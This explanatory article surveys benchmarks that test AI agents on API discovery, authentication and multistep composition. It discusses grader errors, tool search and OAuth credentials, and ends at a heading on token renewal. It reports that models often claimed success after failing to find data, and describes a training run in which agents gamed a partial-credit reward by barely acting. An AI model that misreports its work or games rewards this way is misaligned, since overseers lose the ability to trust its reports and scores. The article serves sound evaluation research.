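# Testing whether AI agents can find, authenticate to and combine APIs

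## What API tasks ask of an agent and what a score is meant to show

An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or an action from another. A shop's website charges a card through a payment company's API, and a phone app gets forecasts through a weather service's API. Since 2023, researchers and software companies have built tests of whether AI agents can use APIs without a programmer's help. These tests vary considerably in how much of the work they leave to the agent.

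Most web APIs run over HTTP, the protocol browsers also use. The calling program sends a request to an address called an endpoint. Each endpoint handles one kind of request, such as listing invoices or creating a customer. A request has a method (GET to read, POST to create, PATCH to change), usually some parameters, and often a credential, which is a secret or token that proves who is calling. The server replies with data and a three-digit status code. Code 200 means success, 401 means the credential is missing or no longer valid, 403 means the caller lacks permission for the action, and 429 means the caller has sent too many requests too quickly.

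Developers learn the details of a service from its documentation. For *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected documentation for thousands of services. For each endpoint, they recorded a description, the HTTP method, the required and optional parameters, sample code and an example response.

An AI agent is a language model that acts on outside systems. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots mainly by their environment. A chatbot only exchanges text with a person, while an agent changes things elsewhere and adjusts to the results. The model itself only produces text, so a second program, the harness, runs the model on a task, executes the calls in its output and feeds the results back. A tool is any function that the harness lets the model call. Many tools do little more than call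 one endpoint, but a tool can also be general enough to send any request to any address.

Many services now offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The agent's software sends a server the message "tools/list", receives a list of available tools, and runs one with "tools/call". Under the MCP specification, a server may limit this list to the tools that the caller's credential permits.

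Researchers use this vocabulary loosely. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that writers use "tool calling", "tool retrieval" and "orchestration" almost interchangeably, although the terms refer to different levels of capability. The number of "APIs" a paper reports is often the number of endpoints.

The terms for the test are more settled. Anthropic defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as the logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance. A grader may be ordinary code that inspects a database or another language model that reads the record of the run.

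### One job, step by step

Suppose a company asks an agent to list every unpaid invoice in a billing service that the agent has never used, total them per customer, and post the totals to a chat channel.

The agent first searches the documentation for the endpoint that lists invoices. It finds three candidates: a deprecated version, a summary report that rounds its figures, and the current endpoint, which is the only suitable one. The agent also has to work out what "unpaid" means in this service, which sorts invoices into draft, open, overdue and part-paid. Drafts don't count as unpaid because nobody owes money on them.

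The agent's first request returns a 401 (unauthorized). According to the documentation, a caller must exchange an identifier and a secret for a temporary token, and the token's scope (the set of actions it permits) must include reading invoices. The company has stored both credentials where the agent may use them. The agent obtains a token, repeats the request and gets a 200 (success).

The first response contains 100 invoices and a marker that points to the next page. The service holds 340 unpaid invoices, so there are four pages. On the third request, the server returns a 429 error with an instruction to wait thirty seconds. An agent that gave up here, or never noticed the marker on page one, would still have real invoices to add up. It could post a table that omits most of the debt, and no system would raise an error.

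Each invoice identifies its customer only by a number, so the agent uses those numbers to fetch the names from a second endpoint. Amounts are in cents, and a part-paid invoice shows both the original sum and the sum still due. The agent adds up the sums still due, then moves to the chat service, which is a different API with a different credential. That service accepts only a channel's internal identifier, so the agent must look it up before posting.

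API tasks require four abilities. Discovery is finding out which services and endpoints exist and which the task needs. Authentication is obtaining a credential, using it properly and renewing it when it expires. Reading completely and patiently means fetching every page of a list and waiting when the server's response requires it. Composition is using the output of one call as the input of the next until the task is complete.

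*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently, scoring seven abilities separately. The benchmark comes from Postman, which sells software for building and testing APIs. Two of the abilities, authentication and discovery, have the same names here. Pagination and error recovery make up most of patient reading, while multistep execution and statefulness (checking that a change took effect) belong to composition. The seventh, schema repair, means correcting a request that the server rejected because its contents had the wrong form.

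The finer division is useful because a developer can't tell from a bare "fail" whether an agent doing the invoice job chose the wrong endpoint or stopped at page one. Wan and colleagues also point out that an agent that recovered from an expired credential gets the same "pass" as one that never encountered the problem.

### The claim behind a score

People who publish a score on jobs like this one usually want it to support the general claim that the agent can do such jobs unaided when given legitimate access to an unfamiliar service. The score covers only a limited set of trials, on services the testers chose and in a harness they wrote, so they also need to argue that the result generalizes.

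Psychologists have worked on arguments of this kind since the 1950s, because they too test for things that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies their term "construct" to a model's capabilities, which can't be measured directly as a person's height can. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its subject, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 61.2%, the ability was defined as a composite of several others. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component separately in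 those cases, which the division into four or seven abilities allows.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows from psychology two ways a test can fail to measure its construct. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the ability. If the billing service in the invoice job held only 60 unpaid invoices, they would fit on one page, and the job would not test whether an agent reads past the first page. Construct irrelevance means that something outside the ability raises or lowers the score. A grader that rejects "48210" because it expects "48,210" lowers the score of an agent that did everything right. Using a billing service whose documentation the model saw many times in training raises an agent's score.

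*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) states the requirement for agents as a pair of equivalences:

capability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive grade

The left-hand equivalence, task validity, means that an agent completes the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The right-hand one, outcome validity, means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. No real test satisfies either perfectly, but the two kinds of failure need different fixes. For example, improving the grader doesn't fix a task that an agent can complete without the ability being tested.

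### Other explanations of a pass

An agent that passes the invoice job may have the four abilities, but at least five other things could explain the pass. A tester has to rule them out before making the general claim.

Popular services have public documentation and appear in a lot of public code, so a model trained on that material may call the right endpoint from memory. This helps a company that uses the popular service, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a billing service that launched last month. Bean and colleagues warn that memory of closely related material can undermine a result even when the test items never leaked. Designers can respond by inventing the services, as Wan and colleagues did, or by withholding some applications until the test.

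An agent may pass an API test without having to set up its own access. Qin and colleagues took all their services from one marketplace, RapidAPI, where a single key gives access to all of them. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) started from 5,588 MCP server configurations and removed the servers that required keys, so that anyone could run the test. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) simulates 47 business applications with no authentication. These are sensible choices for studying tool selection or business workflows, but a pass on any of the three gives almost no information about whether the agent could have gained access by itself.

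An agent, or a person helping it, may write fixed values into its program, such as a number that the code ought to fetch or an access token copied from somebody's browser. The program passes today but fails when the data change or the token expires. Testers can make this harder to notice if they use data that never change, often for good reasons, because a copied number will then always match a fetched one. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) recorded the results of outside searches at one moment and hard-coded them into its APIs so that every model would meet the same data.

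The answer may have leaked, because a file or a forgotten endpoint within the agent's reach contained it.

Finally, the grader may pass a run that should fail. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts check 496 verdicts from four well-known benchmarks and found 92 that they judged wrong. In one case, a simulated customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without calling a return tool. The grader passed the run because the final database matched the expected one, as both were unchanged from the start.

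The figure of 92 includes undeserved failures as well as undeserved passes. On τ²-bench, the benchmark with the returned orders, the experts disagreed with 11 of 112 verdicts, and in eight of those 11 the grader had failed an agent that did the job. Vaghasiya and colleagues present their own benchmark as the remedy, so they have some interest in the result, but the cases they describe are specific enough for others to check.

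With lenient grading, an agent can pass without completing the task. Under the other four explanations, the totals in the chat channel may be entirely correct, but the pass still does not show that the agent has the ability being tested. Inspecting the results more carefully will not expose these problems, so a tester has to change the task or look at how the agent produced the results.

### From single calls to long workflows

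The first benchmarks, in 2023, mostly tested whether a model could choose and write the right call. Li and colleagues built 73 working APIs and 314 annotated dialogues at three levels. At the easiest level, the model saw descriptions of the APIs it might need. At the next, it had to find a single API by keyword search, and at the hardest, it had to plan, find and make a series of calls from one request. GPT-4 made the correct call 64% of the time at the easiest level, 37% at the next and 70% at the hardest. The two levels with searching had only 50 dialogues each, so the unexpected order of the scores may not mean much, but about two thirds of GPT-4's errors came from failing to use the search properly. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Gorilla*, took 1,645 calls to machine-learning libraries and asked for one call per task. They parsed the model's code into a tree and checked it against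 the reference call, but did not focus on executing the calls. Qin and colleagues worked at a larger scale, with 16,464 real endpoints left after they filtered 53,190 for reliability. They used ChatGPT to judge success, and its pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with those of human annotators 87.1% of the time. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which several of the *Gorilla* researchers later published, checked calls more systematically and extended the checks to serial and parallel calls, according to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026).

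Two benchmarks from 2024 test agents in simulated environments where the effects of each action persist. AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, such as a shop, a music service and a mailbox, with about a hundred fictitious users. According to *Position* (2026), its 750 tasks need 9.5 different APIs on average, some calls use the outputs of others, and a "challenge" set uses applications that appear only at test time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) puts the agent in customer service for a shop or an airline, where it must follow a policy document and a second language model plays the customer. A run passes if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required facts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues concede that this condition is necessary but may not be sufficient, since an agent can issue a refund without asking the customer for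 the confirmation that the policy requires and still pass. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark modelled on *τ-bench*, reports that despite later revisions some tasks are still impossible to solve or lack a single right answer.

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent trials of the same task. If it succeeds in c trials out of n, the estimate for that task is C(c,k) / C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. An agent with six successes in eight trials has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^4 of 15/70, about 21%. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of that time, solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single trial but only roughly 25% in all eight trials. The agent did not have to search for tools, because it received 15 for the shop or 13 for the airline, all relevant to that business.

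The benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 again require agents to search for tools, and their tasks are longer. *LiveMCPBench* offers 527 tools on 70 MCP servers. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks on 36 real servers and adds distractors, which are tools that look relevant but are not needed. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which has 108 tasks across 32 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 took about 27 rounds of tool calls per task. Shepard and Salimans of Zapier, which sells automation between business applications, give the agent only two tools, one that searches the documentation of some 500 endpoints and one that sends requests. Wan and colleagues link up to twenty dependent subtasks in one invented API environment, and success falls as the number of linked subtasks grows.

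Wan and colleagues compare their benchmark with four others to show what earlier work had left out. One of these, SWE-bench, tests whether agents can fix reported faults in real software projects and is not an API test in the ordinary sense. In the table, "exercised" means that a benchmark's tasks involve the ability but the benchmark does not grade it separately.

| Benchmark | Chain with carried state | End state or side effect | Renewing a credential | Reading to the last page | Repairing a rejected request |
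|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | scored | scored | absent | scored | exercised |
| τ-bench | scored | scored | absent | absent | absent |
| BFCL v3 | scored | exercised | absent | absent | absent |
| SWE-bench | scored | scored | absent | absent | absent |
| APIFlow-Bench | scored | scored | scored | scored | scored |

According to the table, composition has had plenty of attention, complete reading has had some in AppWorld, and credential renewal had none before 2026. Wan and colleagues chose the columns and filled them in themselves, describing the marks as "our reading of each benchmark's published task taxonomy". The credential column covers only renewal, so a benchmark can be marked "absent" there and still ask the agent to log in. The table omits the 2023 benchmarks, one of which included a login. In an example from Li and colleagues, the user supplies a name and password, and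 the model exchanges them for a token, which it uses to set a reminder.

The table has no column for discovery either, although APIFlow-Bench tests it. A similar table by Shepard and Salimans does include discovery. It lists API-Bank and the *ToolLLM* benchmark as making the agent retrieve its endpoints, and marks AppWorld's endpoints as "given". Some of these marks are also debatable. The table records no end-state grading for API-Bank, but Li and colleagues count a call as correct when it makes the same database queries or changes as the reference call and returns the same result. Shepard and Salimans's own benchmark, AutomationBench, is again the only one with every feature, but their table has no column for authentication, the one ability of the four that AutomationBench leaves out.

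## Finding the right service and endpoint

In the invoice job, the agent had the billing service's documentation and had to pick one of three candidate endpoints. If a tester showed it only the few tools it needed, it would have nothing to find. If the endpoints had meaningless names and no documentation, the agent would have to call each one and work out what it does from the replies. Existing benchmarks cover this whole range of difficulty, so discovery scores from two of them may not be comparable.

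| What the agent starts with | How it finds a tool | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the tools the task needs | It has nothing to find | Use of tools, with discovery removed |
| The needed tools mixed with distractors | It reads a list and chooses | Selection among visible options |
| A search function over a catalogue | It thinks of search words, then chooses among the results | Search and selection |
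| Documents that mention tools in passing | It reads about the problem and notices the tool there | Search, reading and selection |
| Tools with meaningless names and no documentation | It calls them and watches what happens | Inference from behaviour |

In every row, the tester has already assembled the catalogue. None of the benchmarks below tests whether an agent can search the open web for a translation service, compare several providers and pick one.

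### Choosing from a visible list

The customer-service agent in τ-bench, with its 15 relevant tools, belongs in the top row. *MCP-Atlas*, mainly from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, belongs in the row below. Each of its tasks gives the agent 6 to 37 tools (15.2 on average) and requires 2 to 8 of them (4.1 on average). The distractors come from similar categories, so an agent that needs a project's issue list on GitHub might also see tools for a local Git repository. The prompts never name a server, tool or parameter, and 98.6% of the tasks need tools from at least two servers.

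A language model grades the final answer against a list of factual claims, 4.7 per task on average. It scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0, and the run passes if the average score reaches 0.75. The agent can reach the answer by any route. It can also pass with three out of four claims right, without ever finding the tool needed for the fourth.

Meta's Muse Spark scored highest of the 20 models at 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.2%, though the confidence intervals of these three overlap. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest at 40.2%. The 20 models include GPT-5.5 but none of the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable models, so the best current models would probably score higher.

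The failures are more informative about discovery than the scores. *MCP-Atlas* used an automated diagnosis to assign each of roughly 6,900 failed runs one of eleven main causes. Four causes concern tool calls: making no call (10.5% of failures), failing to recover from an error (10.3%), choosing the wrong tool (9.0%) and sending malformed parameters (6.9%). The other seven, which the paper classes as cognitive, account for 63.3% and include misunderstanding the task, misreading a response, combining results wrongly and stopping too early.

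A wrong choice of tool was the main cause of 9% of the 6,900 failures, or about 620 runs. Since 20 models each attempted 1,000 tasks, that is only about 3% of all 20,000 runs. For Claude Opus 4.7, it works out to three or four tasks in 1,000.

These numbers probably understate the problem, because an agent can miss the right tool without choosing a wrong one. Suppose a question needs both a weather tool and a maps tool, and the agent answers after checking only the weather. That failure may well be classified as "early termination", which accounts for 42.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures. The older reasoning model o3 Pro made no tool call in 40.1% of its failed runs, although the tasks required outside evidence, and it's hard to call those selection failures.

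### Searching a catalogue

Showing an agent the full list of tools is practical only when the list is short. *Cartograph* (Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment with 374 tools on 22 MCP servers. The tool definitions took up about 38,250 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) before the agent had started on any request. With a search function that returned five tools at a time, one discovery exchange used 475 tokens.

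AutomationBench gives agents a search tool for finding endpoints across its 47 simulated applications, which include Gmail, Slack, Google Sheets, Zoom and Asana. None of them needs a login. The tool covers about 500 endpoints and returns the five best matches. It ranks them with BM25, a standard formula that scores entries by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. A search for "unpaid bills" could therefore miss an endpoint whose description mentions only "invoices", and the agent would have to think of searching for that word instead.

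The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Each domain has 100 public tasks, and the official scores come from a slightly larger private set. Shepard and Salimans started from workflows that Zapier's customers had found difficult to automate, used language models to write tasks from them, and then made the easy ones harder by adding irrelevant records, similar names and overriding policies. The agent gets one instruction, may not ask questions and has at most 50 steps.

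One task on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* illustrates the difficulty. A user asks the agent to mark the Meridian Corp Platform Deal as won and notify the right team "per our routing policy". The sales system holds deals for Meridian Corp, Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. A spreadsheet lists two exchange rates and two customer tiers. Only the newer ones are valid, so €120,000 converts to $156,000 and the customer counts as "Enterprise". The routing policy is in an email that the prompt does not mention. Under that policy, the agent must also notify a second team because the customer has an open critical support case, which is filed under Meridian's parent company.

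The grader then checks six conditions on the final data. Three require the right deal to be marked as won and a correct email to each of two teams. The other three forbid emails to teams that an agent might contact by mistake. A run that fails any of the six scores zero.

Most of this difficulty lies in working out which service holds a fact. A search over API descriptions helps only with finding the endpoint that reads it. An agent can find the endpoint that reads email with one search and still never think to look for the policy there. Shepard and Salimans report this as a common failure. When a general search found nothing, models often gave up or assumed the data was in the sales system when it was in a spreadsheet, and they usually reported success anyway.

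In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 9.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 9.6% and GPT-5.4 with 7.6%. Each of the top two models failed about 70% of the tasks that the other solved. Scores have since risen sharply, and the best model in each domain on Zapier's current leaderboard scores between 43% (human resources) and 68% (marketing and operations). According to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), Google reports that Gemini 4 Neon ranks first with an overall score of 56.3%.

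Another leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, shows 79.3% for the same model. It uses Zapier's private tasks but a more lenient measure. *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) explains that the measure divides the conditions into objectives, which the agent has to achieve, and guardrails, which hold at the start and must not be broken. The score is the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking a guardrail. An agent that achieves four of six objectives and breaks no guardrail gets partial credit here but none under Zapier's rule. In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro stood about ten points above GLM-5.2's 27.8% on this measure, which puts it near 38%, roughly four times Gemini's April score under Zapier's rule.

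Some scores also reflect refusals. Claude Fable 5.1's safety classifier refused steps in some tasks, so another model, Claude Opus 5, had to fill in on 260 of the 657 tasks. Zapier lists the pair at 31.4% and excludes it from the domain rankings. That score doesn't measure how well Fable 5.1 itself finds and uses APIs.

### What searching costs

A tester can estimate how much of a low score is due to discovery by running the same tasks with and without the discovery step. Shepard and Salimans did this with three sets of tools.

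| Tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search over raw API descriptions | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| Search over Zapier's simplified descriptions | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Only the Zapier tools that the task needs | 14.3% | 3.8% |

Gemini scores 4.7 points higher in the bottom row than in the top one, but only 1.5 of those points come from removing the search, so 1.5 is the better estimate of how much discovery lowers its score. The other 3.2 points are the difference between the top and middle rows. The agent has to search in both, but in the middle row it reads descriptions that Zapier wrote for its automation products instead of raw API descriptions. Shepard and Salimans think that models find Zapier's descriptions easier to digest.

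Even this estimate is rough. Clearer descriptions may also be easier to find, so some of the 3.2 points could be due to discovery. On the other hand, a short list of tools reveals part of the solution, since an agent that sees a spreadsheet tool among five others can infer that the task involves a spreadsheet. The scores also come from single runs, which typically vary by up to a point, and 1.5 points is only about ten tasks.

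A narrow set of tools seems to help the weaker model more when the loss from searching is measured as a share of the tasks each model can solve. Gemini failed 85.7% of the tasks even with exactly the right tools, so searching could hardly have made its results on those tasks worse. When it had to search, it lost about a tenth of the tasks it could solve with the right tools. Haiku's success rate fell from 3.8% to 2.0%, a loss of nearly half, though this fraction is uncertain because Haiku solved so few tasks.

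To check that the tasks were solvable, Shepard and Salimans also ran them with written hints. The hints identified which endpoints to call and gave clues about the parameters without revealing their values. With this help, even small models such as Haiku scored around 80% to 100%. Haiku had scored only 3.8% when given the right tools but no hints, so most of the difficulty must lie in working out what to do with the tools.

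Failure to find endpoints in this catalogue must cause few missed objectives for the strongest current models. Gemini 4 Carbon completes 94% of the objectives on Artificial Analysis' version if broken guardrails don't count against it. An agent can't normally update a record without finding an endpoint that updates it, so failure to find endpoints can explain at most the 6% or so of objectives that the model misses.

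Zapier sells connections to more than 9,000 applications, so it benefits from a finding that agents do better with its descriptions than with raw APIs. Zapier says it also needed the benchmark to choose models for its own products. The tasks and all three toolsets are public, so others can repeat the comparison with newer models.

The tasks have also been used for training, which exposed a weakness in the reward. *How Zapier Turned AutomationBench Into a Continuous Agent Improvement Loop*, by Prime Intellect, which supplied the training software, describes a run in which API calls dropped to near zero while the reward stayed flat. Partial credit, which Zapier offers as a training reward, leaves some room for an agent to score without discovering anything, because an idle agent satisfies every condition that forbids an action. The official score does not, because every task requires at least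 one change to the data. Shepard and Salimans say that they used the loopholes found in training to strengthen the reward.

### Separating a bad search from a bad choice

When an agent fails to use a needed tool, either its searches never returned the tool or the agent saw it and did not call it. Two measures distinguish these cases. Surfaced recall is the share of needed tools that appeared in at least one search result during the run. Invoked recall is the share that the agent called.

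Suppose the invoice job needs four endpoints: one to list invoices, one to fetch a customer's name, one to look up a channel and one to post a message. The agent's searches return all of them except the channel lookup. The agent calls the invoice and message endpoints but not the one for names, so it posts a table of customer numbers. Surfaced recall is 75% (3/4) and invoked recall is 50% (2/4). Finding the channel lookup would take a better search function or better queries, but to fix the missing names, the developer would have to look at how the agent chooses among results.

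Both measures need a list of the needed tools, and that list can be wrong. If a second endpoint returns invoices with the names already included, an agent that uses it gets a lower recall even though it has done well. Recall also doesn't penalise unnecessary calls, so an agent that called every tool in the catalogue would score 100%.

Agyemang and colleagues tested the search function alone, without an agent. They wrote 49 requests, each with one correct tool, and counted how often the search ranked that tool in the top five of 374. Their system, which compares meanings, did so for 81.6% of the requests, and simple keyword matching did so for 59.2%. Their system ranked the correct tool first for only 44.9%. They built the system and also wrote the requests, and they tested only 49, so the exact percentages shouldn't be relied on heavily.

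Search matters more in long jobs because the agent has to find every tool. If a job needs four tools and each search independently has an 81.6% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 0.816⁴, or about 44%. At 59.2% per search, it is about 12%. A good agent does better than this because it can rephrase a query and try again, which a single-query test does not allow.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, includes tool search as part of a much larger test. It has 511 tools in 16 simulated application domains, and the agent finds them by describing what it needs in ordinary language. The tools that a search returns join the agent's working set. When the set is full, the harness drops the tool that has gone unused the longest, so an agent in a long conversation may have to search for the same tool again. The benchmark also has smaller catalogues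 of 276, 165 and 30 tools, which let a tester check how performance depends on catalogue size.

The best of 12 models succeeded in fewer than half of the 258 main scenarios, but this rate is a poor measure of discovery because it also depends on how well the agent reads images. Users in these scenarios send photos and screenshots, often several, and sometimes change their minds halfway through. In 53% of failures, the agent followed the correct workflow but took wrong information from an image. Smaller models more often failed at deciding what to do. To assess discovery in a test like this, a developer would need the recall figures for each run.

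### Tools that appear only in documents

Company manuals often mention the tool needed for an internal procedure partway through describing it. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this situation. It extends τ-bench with an invented bank whose customer-service agent has 14 permanent tools and 698 documents about accounts, cards, fees and internal rules. Another 51 tools are listed only in these documents, along with their parameters. To use one, the agent passes the tool's name and arguments to a general-purpose tool built for such calls.

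In one scenario, a customer has lost a wallet and wants to freeze a bank card, but the card's rules and transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead. The agent can't know which tool it needs until it has read the policy. If it searched only for "freeze card", it might find a working tool and use it correctly, even though the card should be cancelled. The average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls.

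The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of the 97 tasks in a single attempt. No model scored above 13.4% on pass^4, the chance of succeeding in all four attempts. Shi and colleagues then removed the need to search by giving agents exactly the documents each task required. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with these documents, scoring 39.7%.

The two top scores belong to different models, but Opus 4.5 performed about as well as GPT-5.2 when both had to search the files with terminal commands. A loss of around 14 points is therefore a reasonable estimate for one model. That is more than a third of Opus's score when it was given the documents, compared with a loss of about a tenth for Gemini on AutomationBench. The documents contain policies as well as tools, so part of the loss comes from policies that the agent never found. Opus 4.5 failed 60% of the tasks even when it was given everything it needed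 to read.

These scores date from March 2026, and AutomationBench scores have risen so much since April that 25.5% is a poor guide to current agents. The comparison between searching for the documents and already having them is more likely to remain useful, and a tester can repeat it with any model.

Shi and colleagues had two reviewers who had not written the tasks confirm that each task could be solved from its documents. After the experiments, they also rechecked the runs for unintended shortcuts. The second check matters in a test of discovery because a tool name leaked through an error message or a prompt would let an agent skip reading the documents.

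### Learning what a tool does by trying it

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) removes the documentation altogether. Its simulated computer system has 28 tools for jobs such as reading files and testing network connections, but their names are scrambled into strings such as "fn_x9". Parameters have names like "arg_1", and the agent learns which ones a tool expects only from the error that follows a wrong call. The output labels and the words for success and failure are also scrambled. Only the commands for submitting an answer, skipping a task and ending the session keep their normal names.

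An episode consists of five consecutive tasks, with a limit on the number of actions per task. For example, the agent might have to find a corrupted log file and submit its identifier. Later tasks can reuse the same tools, so an agent that remembers what it has learned has an advantage.

The 15 models completed an average of 93% of episodes with normal names and 32% with scrambled names. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash still completed all 20 of their episodes with scrambled names, while GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 10% and GPT-5.4 Mini from 100% to zero. By August 2026, then, some models could learn an unknown set of tools from scratch, as long as the tools stayed the same.

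Toh and colleagues then made the tools change. In one variant, called mapping drift, some of the tool names swap functions between tasks. The swaps form a closed loop, which an agent can follow to find the tool it needs. Suppose fn_1 used to read files, fn_2 to list folders and fn_3 to test connections. After the swap, an agent that wants to read a file tries fn_1 and gets a folder listing. Listing folders was fn_2's function, so fn_2 must now do something else, and the agent tries it next. It now tests connections, which was fn_3's function, so the agent tries fn_3, which reads the file. Each unexpected result shows the agent which name to try next, so it never has to try a tool outside the loop.

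Instead, the models either kept calling tools whose behavior had changed or retested everything. Some still passed, including Sonnet 5, which completed all its episodes under drift. The pass rate alone would therefore not have shown how inefficiently the models searched. More reasoning effort raised completion rates, but mainly because the models searched for longer. When the researchers combined drift with random failures and time limits, average completion fell to 3%. The best result was 25%, or 50% for a model that also had a persistent memory.

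### APIs that a model already knows

The objection that a model can use memory instead of discovery applies to AutomationBench, which copies the public API descriptions of real products. A model that has memorized Slack's "chat.postMessage" can send that request without searching. The grader checks only the final data, so it scores this run the same as one in which the agent searched for the endpoint and picked the right one from five results. To the extent that this happens, Gemini's 1.5-point loss from searching underestimates the loss on services the model has never seen.

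Toh and colleagues go further and argue that benchmarks with standard names "effectively test an LLM's memorized knowledge". That is too strong for a test like *MCP-Atlas*, where agents see a description of every available tool. They can therefore choose well among unfamiliar tools, and their answers depend on data that the tools return. The objection is stronger when agents have to search for tools, because an agent that remembers the right tool can skip the search that the test is meant to measure.

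One way to rule out recall is to rename everything, as Toh and colleagues did, so that agents cannot have memorised what a name like "fn_x9" means. But scrambling also removes information that any newcomer could fairly use. A programmer who has never seen a system can still guess what "read_file" does from its name. The drop from 93% to 32% therefore combines the loss of memorised knowledge with the loss of ordinary meaning, and Toh and colleagues describe the scrambled names as a worst case. Testing unfamiliar but meaningful names, such as "fetch_document_text", would separate the two effects. If scores stayed high with those names and fell only with names like "fn_x9", memorisation would not be the main explanation for the drop.

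Testers can also alter a familiar API slightly to see whether an agent reads the documentation or works from memory. They might move Slack's message endpoint to a new address, rename one parameter and update the documentation to match. An agent that reads the documentation first would send a correct request, while one that works from memory would send the old request and get an error. The second agent could then read the documentation and end up with the same final data, so the tester would have to record the first request as well as the result. The test is also practical, because real services make changes like these when they release new versions.

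The remaining option is to invent the service, as Wan and colleagues did, and Shi and colleagues did with their bank. A model can still guess endpoint names, because invented APIs tend to follow the conventions of real ones. An agent that needs invoices from an unknown billing service will often be right to try "/invoices" first. Such guessing is useful and would work on many real services, but a tester who wants proof that the agent found the endpoint in the documentation can add an arbitrary string to the name, such as four random digits. An agent that calls "/invoices-7306" on its first attempt almost certainly read the name somewhere.

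## Obtaining, using and renewing credentials

After finding the right endpoint, an agent must learn which authentication scheme the service uses, obtain a credential, attach it to each request, work out what any refusal means, renew the credential when it expires and keep it secret throughout. Many benchmarks leave out most of these steps, and some leave out all of them.

### API keys and OAuth tokens

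An API key is a long string that a service issues to a customer, whose programs then send it with every request. It usually works until somebody revokes or replaces it. Some services require the key in a header, a labelled line sent with the request, and others require it as a parameter in the address. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe a request that failed because their software put the key for an economic data service in a header when the service required a parameter. The resulting error message was that no key had been set.

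Many large services use OAuth 2.0 instead. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued this one in 2012. OAuth lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. The usual flow has six steps:

1. The program sends the user's browser to the service's authorization server, along with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The user logs in there and approves the request.
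3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the program with a short-lived code.
4. The program exchanges the code for an access token and often a refresh token as well.
5. The program attaches the access token to each API request.
6. When the access token expires, the program sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token.

Access tokens usually expire quickly, so a thief who copies one can't use it for long. The refresh token lasts longer, but the client sends it only to the authorization server, not to the API.

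Approval should come from a person. If an agent with a browser and the user's password clicked through the approval page itself, nobody would have decided what the agent may do. A fair test of this flow would have the agent request suitable scopes and pass the approval link to the user, and would not count the handover as a failure. The tester could also check whether the agent requested more access than it needed. The invoice job only requires permission to read invoices, so requesting permission to issue refunds would be a mistake even if the user approved it.

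Some jobs, such as the invoice job, involve no user. In that job, the agent exchanged an identifier and a secret for a temporary token, using OAuth's client credentials grant. Under the standard, servers should not issue a refresh token in this case, so the agent renews its access by repeating the exchange.

### Telling a 401 from a 403

After a 401, the agent should obtain or renew a credential and repeat the request. After a 403, a fresh token with the same scope will normally fail too, so the agent must either get wider permission from somebody or stop. Under the IETF's standard for bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, an expired or revoked token produces a 401 labelled "invalid_token", and a token with too narrow a scope produces a 403 labelled "insufficient_scope".

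Real services don't always return a status code that identifies an access problem. The HTTP standard lets a server reply with 404 (not found) to hide something from callers who lack permission. The economic data service replied to the misplaced key with 400, the general code for a bad request. An agent therefore has to read the message as well as the status code.

A tester can check whether an agent understands the difference between a 401 and a 403 error by giving it a valid token that lacks permission to read invoices. A competent agent makes a request, perhaps consults the documentation, and reports which permission it needs. An agent that renews its token five times has treated a 403 (insufficient permission) as a 401 (missing or invalid credentials). Neither run changes any data, so the tester has to look at the requests to tell them apart.

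### Renewing an expired token

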